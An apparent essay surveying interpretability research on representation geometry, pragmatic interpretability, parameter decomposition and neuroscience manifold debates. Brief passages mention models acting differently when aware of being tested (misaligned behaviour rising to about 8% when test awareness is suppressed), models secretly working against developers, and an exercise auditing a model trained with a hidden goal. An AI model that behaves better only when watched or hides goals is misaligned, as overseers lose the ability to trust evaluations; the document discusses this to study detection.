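To test detection, researchers should train the curved monitor and a linear probe on the same labelled conversations. They would fix the false-alarm rate in advance and count how many real cases each one catches in conversations from actual use. To test prediction, one team would use the geometry to list inputs on which it expects the model to fail, and publish the list before running any of them. A second team with the same amount of time but no access to the activations would make its own list. The first team's list would have to include failures that the second team missed.

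## Whether interpretability should be organised around a theory

A team following a geometric theory would work differently from a team trying to fix a particular fault in a model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers. This would be a major surprise to a theorist, because a theory that connects shapes to computations should have predicted it. The theorist would then try to find out when models compute with a circle, perhaps by training small models on different mixtures of plain and cyclic arithmetic. An engineer who wants correct answers about dates would notice instead that the model often gets the sum right and then fails to turn it into a month. The engineer would try better prompts or more training on that step, and could ignore the circle. The theorist would set aside other work, such as studying a steering method that works in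 one model for no known reason.

In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues) identified gaps of both kinds, saying that researchers needed better concepts and methods and also needed to work out how to apply them to specific goals. Its contributors later focused on different gaps. Atticus Geiger and Tom McGrath helped write Goodfire's opening post on geometry, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to practical problems, and Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq worked on explaining a model's weights.

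### What a theory would add

The main argument for a theory is that separate findings don't build on each other. Researchers have traced line-breaking in one model, date arithmetic in another and number comparison in a third, but none of these results allowed them to predict the next. If general laws exist, each explained computation should make the next one quicker to explain. Researchers could check this by recording, over several years, how long comparable problems take to solve.

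Another argument is that every tool already relies on an assumption about shape, usually an unstated one. Goodfire gives the example of a curve on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "car" is further along, and "wire" is near the other end. An SAE rebuilds this curve from 23 directions, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Port", the token "Horde" and the names for parties in legal opinions. None of the labels mentions rhyme. The example is persuasive about SAEs, but rhyme is also an interpretation. The curve might instead follow spelling, since many of the words contain "or". Testing "war", which rhymes with "-ore", and "word", which contains "or" but doesn't rhyme, would help to separate the two.

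A researcher who starts from problems can reply that a tool's assumptions matter only when they make it fail at some task, and that testing the tool on that task would reveal the failure without any theory.

Goodfire is also building AI research agents to automate the study of geometric structure, and of the computations that use it, on a large scale. So far people have examined only a few concepts in a few models, which is one obstacle to a theory that the agents could remove. But an agent that searches thousands of concepts will also find many shapes that arise by chance, and it can collect useful facts only if somebody has decided what to measure.

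### The case for starting from problems

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how networks work, but in December 2025 it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given this up. The team now recommends that researchers start from a real goal, such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers, and then choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that would show progress towards the goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

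The team's main evidence is its own work on SAEs in 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of directions. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much the improvement mattered. The team learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that a probe using a few SAE directions would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs were still useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

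*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its example of success. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted the direction for this awareness. The paper emphasises that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods. It also mentions the possible flaw that the direction might itself contain concepts related to misalignment.

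This advice would stop some geometry projects and redirect others. The team thinks toy models and very small language models often have quirks that large models lack, so it wants a convincing link to a real goal before anyone studies them. Much of the evidence for geometric theories comes from such models, including the belief-state transformers and the networks for modular addition. The team also tries to drop a research direction after about two weeks if it shows no promise. However, a proxy task can test a prediction about the effect of an intervention. The task doesn't have to be useful in itself, as long as understanding the phenomenon matters for the larger goal. One such prediction is that equal steps along the month curve change the output by equal amounts.

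Many researchers believe the most important discoveries come from curiosity. One commenter on the post argues that nobody could have said in advance what the biggest breakthroughs would be good for, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They recommend practical work to the next researcher because they think too many people already prefer undirected research, though they admit this is hard to judge.

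*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers compare interpretability methods, which have extra overhead, with methods that ignore a model's internals and don't have that overhead. The work that survives is then whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. The worry is reasonable for the steering benchmarks, where a good prompt is very hard to beat. A benchmark that scored correct predictions would avoid the problem, because a method could then win by producing understanding.

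The two sides also expect different results. The problem-led side expects simple tools to keep matching geometric ones on the tasks that matter, while the theory-led side expects geometric tools to do better on harder tasks and findings about one model to save researchers work on the next. So far, simple tools have mostly matched geometric ones. Flat regions did about as well as a fitted curve on weekdays, though following a curved route between personas improved coherence. Nobody has properly tested whether knowing one model's geometry saves work on a new model.

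### Explaining the weights instead

Some researchers still want a complete explanation but doubt that geometry can provide it. Activations are the inputs and results of a model's computations, while the weights determine the computations. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out that reading the activations doesn't immediately explain what produced them. For example, when Qwen compares numbers, the curve of numbers is easy to see in its activations, but the model does most of the comparison along single directions.

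The leading alternative is parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights rather than the activations. It also comes from Goodfire, which published a summary of it on 5 May 2026, two days before its opening post on geometry. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They approximate each weight matrix by a sum of simple pieces,

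W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

and put whatever is left over into a remainder. Each piece takes the inner product of the incoming activation with its V and writes that amount along its U. Training looks for pieces of which the model needs only a few at any one token. A separate network predicts how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, researchers should be able to remove the piece, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

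Researchers should also be able to remove any combination of unneeded pieces without changing the network's output. Suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2, and somebody splits this weight into A = 2, B = 2 and C = −2, claiming that the network needs only A for the input 1 and only B for the input 3. Both claims pass a test that removes everything else, so the network seems to have a separate mechanism for each input when it has only one. But if we remove only C, the weight becomes 4 and the answers are wrong. To find such failures during training, Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

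The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. Many pieces responded to recognisable kinds of text, and those in the attention layers often spanned several heads. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

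| Weights used | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The needed pieces therefore leave out a lot of what the model learned late in training. The supposedly unneeded pieces can also affect the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the adversary searched for 20 steps and 25 when it searched for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

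This strictness matters for anyone who explains a behaviour with a small part of a network. For one prompt that needed a closing angle bracket, the team found 14 pieces that predicted the bracket with the rest removed. The same 14 failed completely against the adversary. For a similar prediction, the explanation the team found using the adversary had 162 pieces.

To demonstrate control, the team changed the output of one piece so that the model completed emoticons with an "o" to make a surprised face. Light fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between this effect and side effects than the edit did. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning did better than the edit on nearby text but not on text in general. The team says it cherry-picked this task.

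In a forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader suggested that the method depends on pieces that matter for only a few tokens. The reply was that the method can find pieces that matter almost everywhere, but would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if the model always used all of them. The team also acknowledges that its diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function connecting them.

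A supporter of geometry can reply that the pieces still need interpreting. To know what a piece does, a researcher has to know which activations lie along its V, which is a question about representation geometry. A piece also reads only one weighted sum, so rotating a circle takes at least two pieces. A list of pieces could therefore break up a rotation much as an SAE breaks up a curve. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group pieces, but rarely used it because the individual pieces were usually interpretable.

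The line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a good test, because researchers have already found both the curves and the rotation in the weights. If the curve is the better description, a few angles should predict how a head responds to line widths left out of the fit. If the pieces are better, they should predict the effects of changing the weights more accurately than the angles do.

### The record of neuroscience

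Neuroscientists have argued about similar claims for years. Humphries (2020) distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing recordings to fewer dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of them, from a strong one, that it shows how neural circuits compute. He shows that innocent-looking choices in the analysis can make either principle appear true. He also describes phenomena that the strong principle doesn't address, though he concludes that both principles apply to the brain. Perich and Narain, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, take a stronger position and regard manifolds as descriptions of something biologically real, the collective states that a population of neurons can reach. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* (2024) still called the value of manifolds for understanding computation contentious.

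One candidate law, that neural activity has few dimensions, shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Many neuroscientists expected it to hold, but *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* found that visual responses to a varied set of natural images have about 150 dimensions, and found no truly low-dimensional organisation even for simple patterns. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay in defence of the idea, requires only that a manifold have fewer dimensions than the population has neurons. Activity with 150 dimensions could meet that standard in any recording of more than 150 neurons, so this defence makes the claim much weaker. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) weakens the claim further, because a property that random networks share can't show that the brain has a special design.

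The choice of tool matters too. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that two common ways of encoding information produce strongly curved shapes, which the usual methods would miss because they are designed to find flat ones.

Defenders of manifolds also have good examples. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* answers critics who say that manifolds have taught us nothing new. It describes work by Matthew Kaufman and colleagues on how an animal can prepare a movement without making it, even though the same neurons are active during preparation and movement. They found that the two use perpendicular dimensions of neural activity. Later studies found similar separations in other tasks, so this may be the closest the field has come to a general rule.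 In the interview *Juan Gallego discusses how manifolds are transforming our understanding* (Middlebrooks, 2026), Gallego says there is plenty of evidence that manifolds are real and useful.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that could have refuted the idea. Sadtler and colleagues connected monkeys' neural activity to a computer, controlled how it produced behaviour, and found that the manifold limited how the monkeys could change their activity. Researchers can run such tests more easily on language models, because they can read and change every activation. Slow progress in neuroscience is therefore weak evidence that geometric theories of language models will fail. But Humphries' warning about analysis choices applies just as much to language models. In *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, Westheimer (2026) likewise notes that the results depend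 critically on the data and on whether the tools suit them.

### Making a theory answerable to evidence

Researchers should publish their predictions before they fit any shape. A prediction should name the model, layer, token and inputs, give the expected order and spacing of the values, and specify what result would refute it. The logarithmic scale for years in GPT-2, which counts back from 2019, still needs such a test because Modell and colleagues chose it after the fact. On this scale, the distance from 1999 to 2009 should be

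log(20/10) / log(100/90) ≈ 6.6

times the distance from 1919 to 1929. For a model released in 2025, the ratio should be

log(26/16) / log(106/96) ≈ 4.9

Anyone could publish this second number now and then measure it.

A null model shows how often a shape appears without its supposed cause. For month circles, one null model is an untrained copy of the network, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. Another is a model trained on text in which researchers have replaced each month name with a random one, so it could learn grammar but not the calendar. If either produced month circles as good as the original network's, the circles would not be evidence that the network had learned the calendar.

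Finding values in the correct order around a circle is weak evidence when few orders are possible, especially in an automated search. Ignoring direction and starting point, four points have three possible orders, so the seasons would appear in the right order a third of the time by chance. An agent that checked 300 concepts with four values each would find about 100 correct orders in a model that had learned none of them. Seven weekdays have 360 possible orders, so a correct weekday circle is much stronger evidence.

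Critics should choose the concepts for the next tests. Most of the well-known examples, such as months, years and ages, have a familiar order. Critics could include concepts for which they expect no smooth shape, such as criminal offences or musical instruments, and choose them before anyone looks at the activations. For each concept, the theorists would have to predict a curve, a tree or separate points, and publish every failed prediction.

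*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an exercise that researchers could adapt for this purpose, in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. For geometry, the organisers could train models on text with a planted variable, as Jerpelea did. The variable's values would form a ring in some models and a line in others, and would have no order in the rest. Teams using curves, SAEs, parameter decomposition and simple probes would receive the models without labels and the same amount of time and computing power. They would report which arrangement they found and predict the effects of interventions that the organisers had kept secret. Because the organisers would know which models had no order, they could count false discoveries as well as missed ones.
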